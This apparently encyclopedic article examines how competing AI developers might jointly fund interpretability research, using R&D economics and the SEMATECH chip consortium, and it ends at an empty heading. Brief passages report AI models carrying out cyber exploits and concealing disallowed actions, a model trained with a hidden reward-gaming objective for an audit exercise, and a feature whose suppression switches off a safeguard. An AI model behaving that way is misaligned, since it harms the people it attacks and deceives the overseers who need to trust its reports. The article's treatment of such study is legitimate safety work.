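# Joint funding of interpretability research by competing AI developers

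## Interpretability research and who pays for it

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations and builds tools for doing so. Researchers work at AI developers (companies that train their own leading AI models), start-ups, universities and nonprofits. Together they receive far less money than developers spend on making models more capable. Chipmakers and drug companies have faced a similar problem, since they all needed certain tools and data but none wanted to pay for them alone. Some formed consortia, through which several firms fund research together under agreed rules. AI developers could in principle do the same for interpretability. How much that would help depends on what the research requires, which results rivals can share, and how large the funding shortfall is.

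### What the research does and what it needs

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually find the line behind a given result. Developers make a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, with an automatic training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. No person decides what any one number is for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, compared the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. He wrote that people set the conditions, but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

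His essay gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers Austin. Nobody can tell from the outside whether the model memorised that answer or worked it out. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found an internal pattern for Dallas that triggered a pattern for Texas. The patterns for Texas and "capital" together then triggered one for Austin. So the model took the intermediate step, although it never wrote the word "Texas". Researchers call each such pattern a feature and a connected group of them a circuit.

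Finding the features is laborious because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, its basic computing units. It spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. To help separate the concepts, researchers train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal state as a short list of active entries from a very long dictionary. Many of the entries match concepts a person would recognise. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion. Researchers can then test a feature by changing it. When Anthropic's team amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature influences behaviour rather than merely accompanying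 it.

Interpretability research takes skilled researchers, computing power to run models and train tools on them, and software for recording and altering internal states. Computing costs vary widely. Amodei noted that outsiders can study many parts of the field without huge computing resources, whereas mapping a leading model's features means running that model at length.

Researchers also need access to a model's internals, and for outsiders this can matter more than money. A company that sells a model only through a chat window or a programming interface lets customers see its outputs and nothing else. A company that releases open weights publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can run, inspect and copy it. According to *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's reasoning models were superior to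 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, but research on models that reason at length before answering had concentrated on R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no view of its models' internal calculations.

They proposed a compromise that the National Deep Inference Fabric already demonstrates. A researcher sends analysis code into the secure system where the model runs, and the code reads the model's calculations there, so the parameters never leave. Bau directs that project, and two of the other authors co-founded interpretability organisations, so they had an interest in the policy they recommended, but they were still right that a developer can grant access without giving its model away.

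### Which results rivals can share

Economists call something a public good if people can use it without using it up and cannot easily be excluded from it. Members can also share a club good without using it up, but they can exclude non-members, which gives firms a reason to pay a consortium's membership fee. Where exclusion fails, firms can free-ride by benefiting from shared research while leaving others to pay for it. A spillover is the benefit other firms get from one firm's research without paying for it. If Anthropic publishes a technique and a rival applies it to its own models, the rival's gain is a spillover. Precompetitive research is research whose results rivals are willing to share because they compete on what they build with them.

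Interpretability produces several kinds of output, and they differ in how well they fit these terms.

Methods are the easiest research output to share. Once a team describes a technique in enough detail, any competent group can apply it to any model it has access to, and one group's use does not reduce another's. A published method is therefore close to a pure public good. A consortium could treat a method as a club good for a while by keeping it secret among its members, but outsiders would then be slower to check it.

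Software costs nothing to copy, and its owner can either release it to everyone or restrict it by licence. Unlike a written method, it needs continual upkeep as models change, and somebody has to pay for that every year.

Trained artefacts, such as sparse autoencoders, are less portable because researchers fit each one to a particular model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved "lens", a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. They released the code, a set of ready-made lenses and an online demonstration on an open-weights model from the Chinese Qwen family. Anybody can run that model and so use the lenses. A rival that cannot run a private model would have little use for a lens fitted to it, and the model's owner might worry about what the lens reveals.

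Findings about one private model are the hardest to share. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to users who announce a harmful purpose. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they added a statement of harmful intent to each, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. They traced the drop to a single refusal-related feature that kept the model from attending to the right answer, and suppressing this feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent. Other developers can learn something general about how refusals work, but they cannot rerun the experiment without Anthropic's weights. The specific finding also describes how to switch off a safeguard. A developer has reasons to withhold similar findings about its newest model.

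Computing time and researchers' hours do not fit any of these categories. While one project is using a chip, another cannot, so members of a consortium would have to agree on how to divide these resources.

### Who pays now

AI developers do not appear to publish what they spend on interpretability. The best available figures are headcounts from 2025, and they are rough.

In a September 2025 tally, organisations working on technical AI safety had an estimated total of about 620 full-time staff, including 122 at organisations listed under interpretability. The compiler found the organisations with an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had.

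| Employer | Organisations filed under interpretability | Full-time staff, 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Anthropic (40) | 40 |
| Start-ups | Goodfire (29), Tilde (5), Guide Labs (4) | 38 |
| Nonprofits | Transluce (15), Timaeus (8), Simplex (2), Decode Research (2) | 27 |
| University groups | David Bau's group (12), Max Tegmark's group (5) | 17 |
| Governments | None | 0 |

The total of 122 is probably too low. The compiler gave each organisation a single category, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety staff and OpenAI's 15 appear under other headings, although both companies had people working on interpretability. The British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff, appears under evaluations. An academic researcher also objected that the count omits people who do relevant work at institutions without a safety label. However, some of the 40 people counted at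 Anthropic may have worked on other safety problems, which would inflate the total.

A second source, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), sorts technical AI safety into research agendas and gives staffing ranges for many of them. The fourteen agendas that involve looking inside models total 384 to 934 full-time equivalents. The largest, with 100 to 200, is reverse engineering, which tries to break a model into parts and describe what each computes. The total counts some researchers more than once because they appear under several agendas, and it includes a few agendas that fit the definition of interpretability only loosely. The review's compilers described themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the subject and spent about two hours on each entry. The two sources together suggest that a few hundred people worked on interpretability in 2025, though that estimate could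 be off by perhaps a factor of three in either direction.

Even less information is public about philanthropic funding. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a programme for academics and nonprofits, focused on detecting deceptive behaviour in language models. The programme includes a competition in which some teams build models with hidden deceptive behaviour and others try to find it, but Schmidt Sciences gives no budget. The data behind the 2025 review list other funders of interpretability agendas, including the foundation Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the US National Science Foundation, mostly without amounts.

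Larger sums appear in reporting on AI safety as a whole. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving supports the nonprofit Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. Redwood is best known for research on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, so the grant does not measure interpretability spending. Stan also reported a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That money would go to every kind of cause, and the projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Several developers also pay into joint safety funds, but those cover much more than interpretability.

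Government support in the United States has consisted more of proposals than of dedicated budgets. Bau and colleagues asked for sustained federal funding of the National Deep Inference Fabric, and for the National Science Foundation and the departments of energy and defence to dedicate computing to interpretability. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, called on the government to name interpretability a strategic priority in its national research plan, after which agencies could request money for grants, prizes and tax credits. The memo also conceded that officials would first need to know more about which developers were making sufficient efforts. Anyone setting fees for a consortium would lack the same information.

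Private investors seem to value the field more highly than its headcount would suggest. In November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders had spoken several times with Goodfire, a start-up that Anthropic backs, as OpenAI's staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The possible purchase price shows that at least one large developer was willing to consider paying heavily for its own interpretability expertise. It is a poor guide to how much Goodfire spends on research each year, because it reflects what a buyer expects the company to be worth.

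### The other side of the gap

Scaling investment is spending on chips, data centres, training runs and staff to make AI models more capable. The funding gap is annual scaling investment minus annual spending on interpretability research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), which covers the company's stock market filing, put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

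Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is a poor guide to its yearly spending because payments run to 2045, and the company expects to make most of the longer-term ones after 2030. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the total, $213.8 billion, depends on contractual conditions or comes with termination rights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) gives a more useful figure of $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026.

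For a rough sense of scale, this comparison assumes that each researcher costs $1 million a year, including pay and computing. The 122 people in the tally would then cost $122 million a year, and the review's upper total of 934 would cost $934 million. Anthropic's contractual payments for a single year would be between 75 and 570 times the cost of the whole field. At $5 million a person, the larger headcount would cost $4.7 billion, or about 7 percent of those payments.

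The comparison overstates the gap in one respect, because much of the computing capacity Anthropic is buying will serve paying customers and some will run interpretability experiments. But even if only a tenth of the $69.8 billion goes towards making models more capable, that is about $7 billion, more than seven times the higher of the two $1 million-a-head estimates, and it leaves out every other developer. The headcounts are also a year older than the payments, and the field may have grown since. These corrections don't come close to removing the gap, but they make any precise ratio worthless.

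### The race between understanding and capability

Amodei's April 2025 essay gave the best-known argument for why this imbalance matters. He wanted interpretability to work like an MRI scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing a model's tendencies to deceive, its vulnerabilities and other serious flaws. He said he would bet strongly on the field getting there within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). But he expected that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts held, society would rely on very powerful systems for three to nine years before anyone could examine them properly. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

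He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He argued that governments should require developers to disclose their safety practices, and should restrict chip exports to China so that democratic countries could use part of their lead to catch up in interpretability. He also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field, adding that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage and that competitors who disliked the prospect should invest more themselves. This last remark is hard to reconcile with joint funding, because a developer that expects a unique advantage from its research does not regard all of it as precompetitive.

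The timetable rests on Amodei's judgement alone. The Federation of American Scientists' memo attributes the five-to-ten-year range to "AI companies" but cites only him, so it adds no independent support. There is also no agreed test for when the MRI would count as working. The argument does not depend on exact dates, however. Amodei said the race is not all-or-nothing, since each advance makes problems easier to diagnose. If so, earlier money is worth more than later money under almost any forecast.

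Since then, two of the field's leading teams have moved towards more immediate goals. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al.) announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted its focus from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and would measure progress with practical tests. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully, but now gave more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

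Lindsey's reasons support part of Amodei's worry. Claude models and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real targets and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and this was becoming less dependable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve far more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. As models write down less of their reasoning, developers have more need for tools that inspect it directly. In December 2026 Lindsey still described improving, evaluating and deploying those tools as urgent work, which leaves little time to meet the 2027 goal.

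The change of direction also affects what rivals might fund together. An investigation into why one company's private model misbehaved is among the hardest outputs to share. Long-term work on general methods is much easier to share, but both teams now emphasize it less. A consortium might fund this work if its members still think it worthwhile.

### Three meanings of closing the gap

People who speak of closing the funding gap can mean quite different things, and the amounts differ by orders of magnitude.

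Equal spending on interpretability and scaling is a useful way to describe the imbalance between them, but it would not work as a budget. Matching Anthropic's contractual payments alone would take $69.8 billion a year, or at least $75 million per researcher by the most generous count. The field's few hundred researchers could not spend that much well, and training more would take years.

A fixed share is more practical. One percent of the same payments would be $698 million a year, within the range of the illustrative estimates for the whole field. A consortium could write a percentage into its membership agreement, and larger developers would automatically pay more. But the percentage wouldn't be based on how much money the research needs. It would also give members a reason to relabel spending. Anthropic's interpretability team now helps to investigate security incidents, and a company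 could count that work as interpretability, security or product maintenance, whichever suited it.

The remaining approach is to start from a stated safety question and estimate the cost of answering it in time. An exercise run by Anthropic gives an example of such a question. One team trained a model with a known defect, a hidden objective of getting high scores from the automatic scoring system used in training. Four other teams, who did not know the defect, received the model and a representative part of its training data. After a period of open investigation, they had to explain the root cause of one of the model's odd behaviours. According to Amodei, several teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools well.

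A funder could turn this into a target by specifying the type of defect, the model, the required success rate and the date. Anthropic's 2027 goal has a date but no numbers for "reliably" or "most model problems". The exercise was easier than the real task in at least one way, because researchers had planted the defect and could check the answers. With a natural defect in a new model, nobody would know for certain whether the investigators had found everything.

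This is the most useful of the three meanings for judging a consortium, and also the hardest to price. The cost might be modest if the question is narrow and a developer grants access to the right model. It might exceed everything now spent on the field if the answer has to hold for every leading model before release. More funding would not remove some of the obstacles. An outside team without access to a private model's internals, for example, cannot answer a question about them.

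## Why rivals underfund shared research and when pooling helps

A firm that pays for research its rivals can also use bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. In a simple contribution game, three equal firms can all use the results of some research, whoever pays for it. Each firm values total spending of G dollars at A ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm and A measures how much the research matters to the firm. An extra dollar is then worth A/G to each firm, which falls as the total grows.

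A firm acting alone stops paying once another dollar brings it only a dollar of value, which happens when total funding, G, equals A. If the three firms set the budget together, they count what another dollar is worth to all of them, 3A/G, and keep funding until G equals 3A. Suppose, for illustration, that A is $100 million. Joint funding then raises the total from $100 million, or about $33 million per firm if split evenly, to $300 million. Each firm pays $67 million more and gets about $110 million more in value, so all three gain.

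However, each firm would gain even more by dropping out while the other two kept paying. Total research funding would fall from $300 million to $200 million, and the firm that left would lose about $41 million in value but save its $100 million contribution. A joint budget therefore needs a way to keep members contributing, such as a contract or the loss of access to results for firms that stop paying.

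Public money can raise the total even when the firms do not coordinate. If a government matches each firm's contribution dollar for dollar, a firm's dollar buys two dollars of research and is worth 2A/G to it. The firms keep contributing until G equals 2A, or $200 million, half of it public. A fixed grant of $100 million would not raise the total in this game, because it would already bring funding to the level where no firm wants to add more. The exact doubling depends on the logarithm, but matching has a more general advantage because it makes each additional dollar of research cheaper for the firm.

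Firms may also value research because it puts them ahead of their rivals. If this competitive advantage makes up a share s of each firm's value, the joint total falls to 3(1 − s)A, because the advantage disappears when all the firms have the result. If s is one half, the firms jointly fund $150 million. If s is two thirds, they fund $100 million, the same as they funded separately in the original game. If s is any higher, pooling reduces research.

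That comparison assumes that a firm acting alone expects to keep an advantage from the research it funds. In a voluntary pool that shares the results with everyone, firms would expect no advantage, and with s at two thirds they would contribute only $33 million in total. Nobody has measured s for interpretability, but Amodei hopes to turn the field into a commercial advantage for Anthropic, which suggests that s is above zero.

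### When coordination raises research

The contribution game takes the value of research as given. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) derived that value from competition between two firms that sell the same product. The price, a − bQ, falls as the firms' combined output Q rises. Without research, each unit costs c to make. A firm's research lowers its own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx. The spillover rate β ranges from 0, when the rival gets nothing, to 1, when the rival benefits as much as the firm that paid. Firm 1's unit cost is therefore c − x₁ − βx₂. Research costs each firm γx²/2, so each further cut in unit cost is more expensive than the last.

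The firms choose their research first and their output afterwards. They always compete on output, and firm 1 ends up producing:

q₁ = ((a − c) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂) / 3b

The last term gives the effect of the rival's research on firm 1. That research lowers firm 1's costs, which adds 2β to the term, but it also lowers the rival's costs and makes it a stronger competitor, which subtracts 1. Firm 1 benefits overall only if β is greater than 1/2.

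Each firm's profit before research costs is b times the square of its output, so whatever raises output also raises this profit. A firm that sets its research budget alone counts only the effect on its own output, with a weight of 2 − β. When the firms set their budgets jointly, they also count the effect on each other, 2β − 1, and the combined weight is 1 + β. This leads to two formulas for the research each firm does:

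Separate budgets: x = (a − c)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

Joint budgets: x = (a − c)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

Joint budgets produce more research than separate ones when β is above 1/2, less when it is below, and the same amount when it equals 1/2. The table shows one case on each side of 1/2, with a − c = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4. The last column gives the amount of research that would maximise the combined benefit to firms and customers if output were also chosen to maximise it.

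| Spillover rate β | Research per firm, separate budgets | Research per firm, joint budgets | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 18.3 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 37.8 |

Coordination cuts the firms' research by 36 percent when spillovers are low and raises it by 61 percent when they are high, though even then the firms do only about a third of the research that would be best for society. Their profits rise by just under 3 percent in both cases, so members' satisfaction with a consortium is poor evidence that it has increased research. They may be pleased to have stopped an expensive contest.

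D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers: Erratum*, corrected their earlier ranking for low spillovers. In that case, firms that compete in both research and output come closest to the socially best amount of research. The two economists also suggested that precompetitive, generic research spills over more than specific development work, because firms find it harder to keep its gains to themselves. β is probably high for published interpretability methods and low for secret findings about one private model, so the case for joint budgets is much stronger for methods.

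In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds a similar split in an economic model with one company that provides a language model and several competing businesses that build products on it. Each business can train the language model further for its own use, which reduces costly errors and helps it win customers from the others. Competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit, so an agreement to maximise joint profit would cut that spending. The provider's safety training benefits every business, but the provider may spend too little on it because its negotiated fees do not capture the full benefit. The main economic model has only one provider and excludes catastrophic risks, so it has little bearing on rivalry between AI developers, but it does show that competition need not reduce every kind of safety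 spending.

### Sharing results and agreeing budgets

Firms in a consortium can agree on how much research each will do without sharing the results, which *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) calls coordination. They can also share all their results while each firm decides what to pay, which the paper calls information sharing. A consortium can do either or both.

In *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) compared ways for firms to share results and set research budgets. When firms shared results but set budgets separately, technology improved less than if they had worked independently, and customers paid higher prices. When firms shared results and agreed their budgets, the combined benefit to firms and customers was higher than under any other arrangement. This held when firms competed by choosing how much to produce, and usually held when they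 competed on price. Flamm and Wang summarise the result in terms of effective research, meaning a firm's own research plus whatever it gains from others, which is highest when firms share results and agree budgets and lowest when they share results but set budgets separately.

The 1988 formulas help explain why. Full sharing sets β to 1. The next table uses the same numbers as before and shows the total cut in each firm's unit cost, including the part from its rival's research.

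| How results spread | Separate budgets | Joint budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Partial spillover, β = 0.8 | 13.6 | 22.0 |
| Full sharing, β = 1 | 12.5 | 28.6 |

When firms set their research budgets separately, full sharing discourages each from paying, because its rival gets everything it discovers. If they set budgets jointly, they take that benefit into account, and sharing increases the return on each dollar they spend. The ranking varies by model. If the spillover rate, β, starts at 0.2, the 1988 formulas put joint budgets without sharing last, at 8.7. Voluntary sharing comes last at any spillover rate in the later models that Flamm and Wang describe, where a dollar of one firm's research adds β dollars to the other's effective research.

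Members of a consortium should commit to budgets before they share results. A shared library of interpretability tools funded by optional donations would resemble a voluntary arrangement. Annual dues under a multi-year contract would be closer to joint funding, though members would still have to agree on an amount that reflects the benefit to all of them.

Real consortia are more complicated than either arrangement. Flamm and Wang point out that the models usually assume every firm joins and leave out public subsidies. Members also run competing projects of their own while they pay for common ones, which has made it harder to test the theory on SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' joint manufacturing research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* describes a model in which two firms do joint and private research at the same time. In the model, the two kinds reinforce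 each other, and joint research makes up between 20 and 80 percent of the total, rising with spillovers. That range is too wide to set a budget, but the result suggests that a consortium need not replace its members' own research.

### Why members still need their own researchers

Sharing a result does not guarantee that another firm can use it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that a firm needs related knowledge to recognise, understand and apply useful outside ideas. They called this ability absorptive capacity. Firms build much of it by doing their own research, so a research budget pays for both new results and the ability to learn from other people's.

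Spillovers give a firm a reason to hire skilled researchers if it can copy its rivals only by keeping such people on staff, whereas in the standard account a firm does less research when rivals can copy it. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, showed formally that this incentive to hire can be strong enough for spillovers to increase an industry's total research. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, later used the idea to study economic growth, including how openness affects the production of ideas.

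To test the argument, Cohen and Levinthal combined a survey of research managers with spending data on 1,719 business units in 318 American manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1977. They expected outside knowledge to prompt more in-house research where it was harder to absorb. They had no measure of that difficulty, so they inferred it from the type of science, treating basic science as harder to absorb because it is usually less tailored to a firm's needs than applied science. Research spending did rise more with the importance of basic science, which is indirect evidence for the argument. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research relative to sales where spillovers were higher, although that result fell just short of statistical significance under one of their methods.

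Absorptive capacity seems to matter a lot in interpretability because methods change quickly and developers often have to refit tools to their own models. If a consortium published a better way to train sparse autoencoders, a member with an experienced team could run it on a private model, check whether the features influence behaviour and notice when the method fails. A member without such a team might not be able to do much with the paper and code.

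Cohen and Levinthal argued that in fast-moving fields, direct participation in joint research is only part of what a firm must spend to benefit, because it also needs in-house skill to use the results. They thought this might partly explain why joint ventures were more common in mature industries, and why ventures set up for basic research often came under pressure to pursue short-term goals. A developer that funded its share of joint research by cutting its own interpretability team could end up with less usable research than before. The need for in-house skill also limits free-riding a little, since a rival that spends nothing on interpretability cannot easily use what others publish.

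### When one large firm pays alone

The firms in the contribution game were equal, but AI developers differ in size. Suppose A is $100 million for the largest firm and $40 million for each of the other two. Without an agreement, the largest firm funds research until the total reaches $100 million. The others would have stopped at a total of $40 million, so they contribute nothing and use the results. If the three firms set the budget jointly, they would fund $180 million of research.

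Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, worked out the same case for two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis values their common defence more and buys as much as it would alone. That is already more than Little Atlantis wants, so Little Atlantis buys none. Total defence is still too low, because Big Atlantis ignores the benefit to its ally. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, calls this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small".

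A large firm will pay alone if its own benefit justifies the cost and no other firm wants more research than it already provides. In the simplest model, one party pays for everything even if it values the shared good only slightly more than the others do. Olson and Zeckhauser found that the burden is less lopsided once the model accounts for the fact that defence spending leaves a country with less for other things. They also described an exception in which a country fighting an all-out war may use free help from its allies to increase its total defence instead of cutting its own effort. Britain maintained or increased its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew.

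Anthropic had the largest interpretability group in the 2025 staff tally, and it publishes many of its methods. This could be because it values the research more than other firms do and lets them benefit, because it expects a private advantage from being first, or because its leaders care about safety for its own sake. Headcounts are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Google DeepMind also had a substantial team, so Anthropic was not paying for this research alone.

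Olson argued that collective action can work in a small group, where every member can see that its decision affects the others and has a reason to bargain. It can also work through selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a party contributes. Leading AI developers are few enough for bargaining to be realistic. A consortium could add selective incentives by giving members early access to tools, training for their staff or a vote on which projects to fund. Keeping the tools from outsiders permanently would be a stronger incentive, but it would also reduce their value for safety.

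### Where the models fit AI developers poorly

In the 1988 model, research is a way to cut production costs. Interpretability research might occasionally do that, for instance by helping engineers find the cause of a fault, but it may earn a developer little extra revenue even if it prevents serious harm. In the models, firms also know β and what their research will achieve. Interpretability researchers know neither, and their results may have commercial uses that nobody expected when the budget was set.

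A more important difference is that one developer's safety failure can harm all the others. A serious accident might frighten customers away from every company's models or lead governments to restrict the whole industry. A firm may therefore gain when its rival uses safety research, because the rival becomes less likely to cause a disaster, whereas in the 1988 model a firm loses when its rival uses research well, because the rival becomes a stronger competitor. If the gain from safer rivals is large enough, joint budgets would increase research even when β is below 1/2. This gain also gives developers a reason to help rivals use the tools, which a consortium formed to cut costs would not have.

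In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models developers who would all lose their stake in the future if any one of them caused a catastrophe. Each developer considers only its own part of that loss when it decides how fast to go, and they compete for a commercial prize that favours whoever arrives first. In the main scenario, three developers get through a critical period of AI development in 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 4.1 percent under the rule. These percentages are not forecasts, because many of the model's inputs are assumptions or come from an existing scenario.

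The model is more useful for comparing the two causes of the race. Gan removes them in both orders and averages the results. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe probability, and the failure to count harm to other developers accounts for the rest. In a version with a lower starting risk of 25 percent, the contest accounts for 44 percent. Developers can therefore share an enormous danger and still have strong reasons to race. More safety research helps, but less than slowing down. If every developer in the model devotes 25 percent of its computing to safety instead of 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe in the race falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Joint funding of interpretability would face the same limit if it didn't change the contest.

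Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, were more hopeful about cooperation between developers. They listed five conditions that make it more likely: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company whose rivals break their word, small gains from breaking it, and large shared losses if everyone does. They recommended joint work on common research problems as one way to make cooperation more likely. A research fund fits the third condition well, since a member whose rivals break their word loses its dues and perhaps some useful findings, whereas a company that delays a product may lose its market. They also noted that being first is not always an advantage. If being first matters less than developers think, s is smaller and more of the research is worth sharing.

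Developers that set a joint research budget to maximise their own profits would make it too small, even if no member cheated, because they would ignore harm to people who neither own nor buy from them. *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* gives the example of AI-generated intimate imagery, whose victims suffer harm that the company behind the system does not. This gives governments a reason to match contributions or require them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* describes one way to require them. If the law made AI developers buy insurance from a company they jointly owned, that insurer could fund safety research from their premiums, and no developer could avoid paying by staying out.

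## SEMATECH, the chipmakers' joint manufacturing research

In 1987 American chipmakers set up SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", to pay for research together. Its fourteen members held about 80 percent of the country's chipmaking capacity. The Defense Department paid about half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. SEMATECH soon ran into several of the problems described in the economic models, including free-riding, members of very different sizes and disagreement over which research was worth sharing. Economists have tried to measure its effects, which is rare for a research consortium.

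### From a joint chip factory to joint research

American companies' share of the world chip market fell from over 50 percent in 1982 to about 38 percent in 1987, while the Japanese share rose from 28 to 44 percent, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control*. The losses were worst in DRAMs, the memory chips computers use for short-term storage. DRAMs are fairly simple to design but very hard to make cheaply without defects. By 1986 only two American companies still sold them on the open market.

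Many people in Japan and the United States gave some of the credit for Japan's rise to its very large-scale integration (VLSI) projects, joint research by the government and chipmakers in the late 1970s. American chipmakers wanted something similar. In February 1987 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that the industry's decline threatened national security and recommended $200 million a year in public money. Congress authorised half that amount. *DRAM Scam*, a hostile article in Reason magazine from early 1992, pointed out that the board's advisers included people from companies that joined SEMATECH.

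SEMATECH's planners first considered jointly making and selling DRAMs. According to Reason, the remaining American DRAM makers did not want a new competitor, and IBM feared it would have to buy the chips if nobody else did. The companies settled on research that each could use in its own factories, and SEMATECH's by-laws barred it from selling chips. A separate plan for a joint DRAM company, U.S. Memories, collapsed in 1990 because important computer makers would not take part.

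Manufacturing research was a good candidate for joint funding because firms could copy each other's methods fairly easily. *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre 1987), a Congressional Budget Office study, reported that chipmakers spent about $2 billion a year on research, but only $200 million to $300 million of it on manufacturing. Their equipment suppliers spent another $500 million. SEMATECH's planned budget, then $250 million a year, would therefore raise American spending on commercial chip manufacturing research by about a third.

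### Dues, control and rights to results

Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of 15 percent of the private half of the budget, or $15 million. The original plan in Webre's study set the cap at 15 percent of total funding, which would have let one company pay over $37 million. Both caps were meant to keep any single company from dominating.

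The minimum and the cap made membership more expensive, relative to sales, for small firms than for large ones. A company with $50 million in chip sales would have paid 2 percent of those sales, while one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3 percent. For *Federal Research* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside the consortium. Most said they had stayed out mainly because they could not afford the minimum.

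A member could leave only after giving two years' notice, so SEMATECH knew some of its income in advance. The law capped combined federal, state and local funding at 50 percent of research costs. According to GAO, it also required an independent auditor to report every year on how SEMATECH used its federal funds.

Member companies planned the research and controlled the board. Their senior executives followed individual projects through a technical advisory board and pressed for corrections when important ones fell behind. SEMI/SEMATECH, a parallel association of 138 equipment and materials suppliers, had one vote on the main board. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, attended meetings but was not a member, and Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change the programme. DARPA still had some influence through its funding. Before releasing funds in May 1988, it made SEMATECH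 promise to provide a detailed operating plan and spend at least 20 percent of its money on outside research.

Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who spent between 6 and 30 months at its site in Austin, Texas, according to Irwin and Klenow (1996), *High-tech R&D subsidies*. Executives told GAO that technology spread most easily through personal contact, which fits the argument that firms need skilled people to use outside research. Of 19 returned employees GAO interviewed, 14 called their time there valuable or very valuable. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor objected that they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more.

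At first, members had an exclusive licence to SEMATECH's knowledge for two years, after which other American firms could use it for a nominal royalty. Suppliers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could sell it only to members for the first year. T.J. Rodgers, the president of Cypress, learned of one such contract through a lawsuit after a supplier refused to show his engineers a new machine for polishing wafers, the silicon discs used to make chips.

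These rules made the results a temporary club good, but the one-year restriction hurt the suppliers that SEMATECH was trying to save, because they needed customers worldwide. SEMATECH dropped the restriction in 1991 and also ended the exclusive licence. Members kept the right to order new equipment first, which gave them a lead of perhaps six to nine months. The president of a market research firm warned GAO that non-members would free-ride if members received no specific advantage.

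### Why members turned to their suppliers

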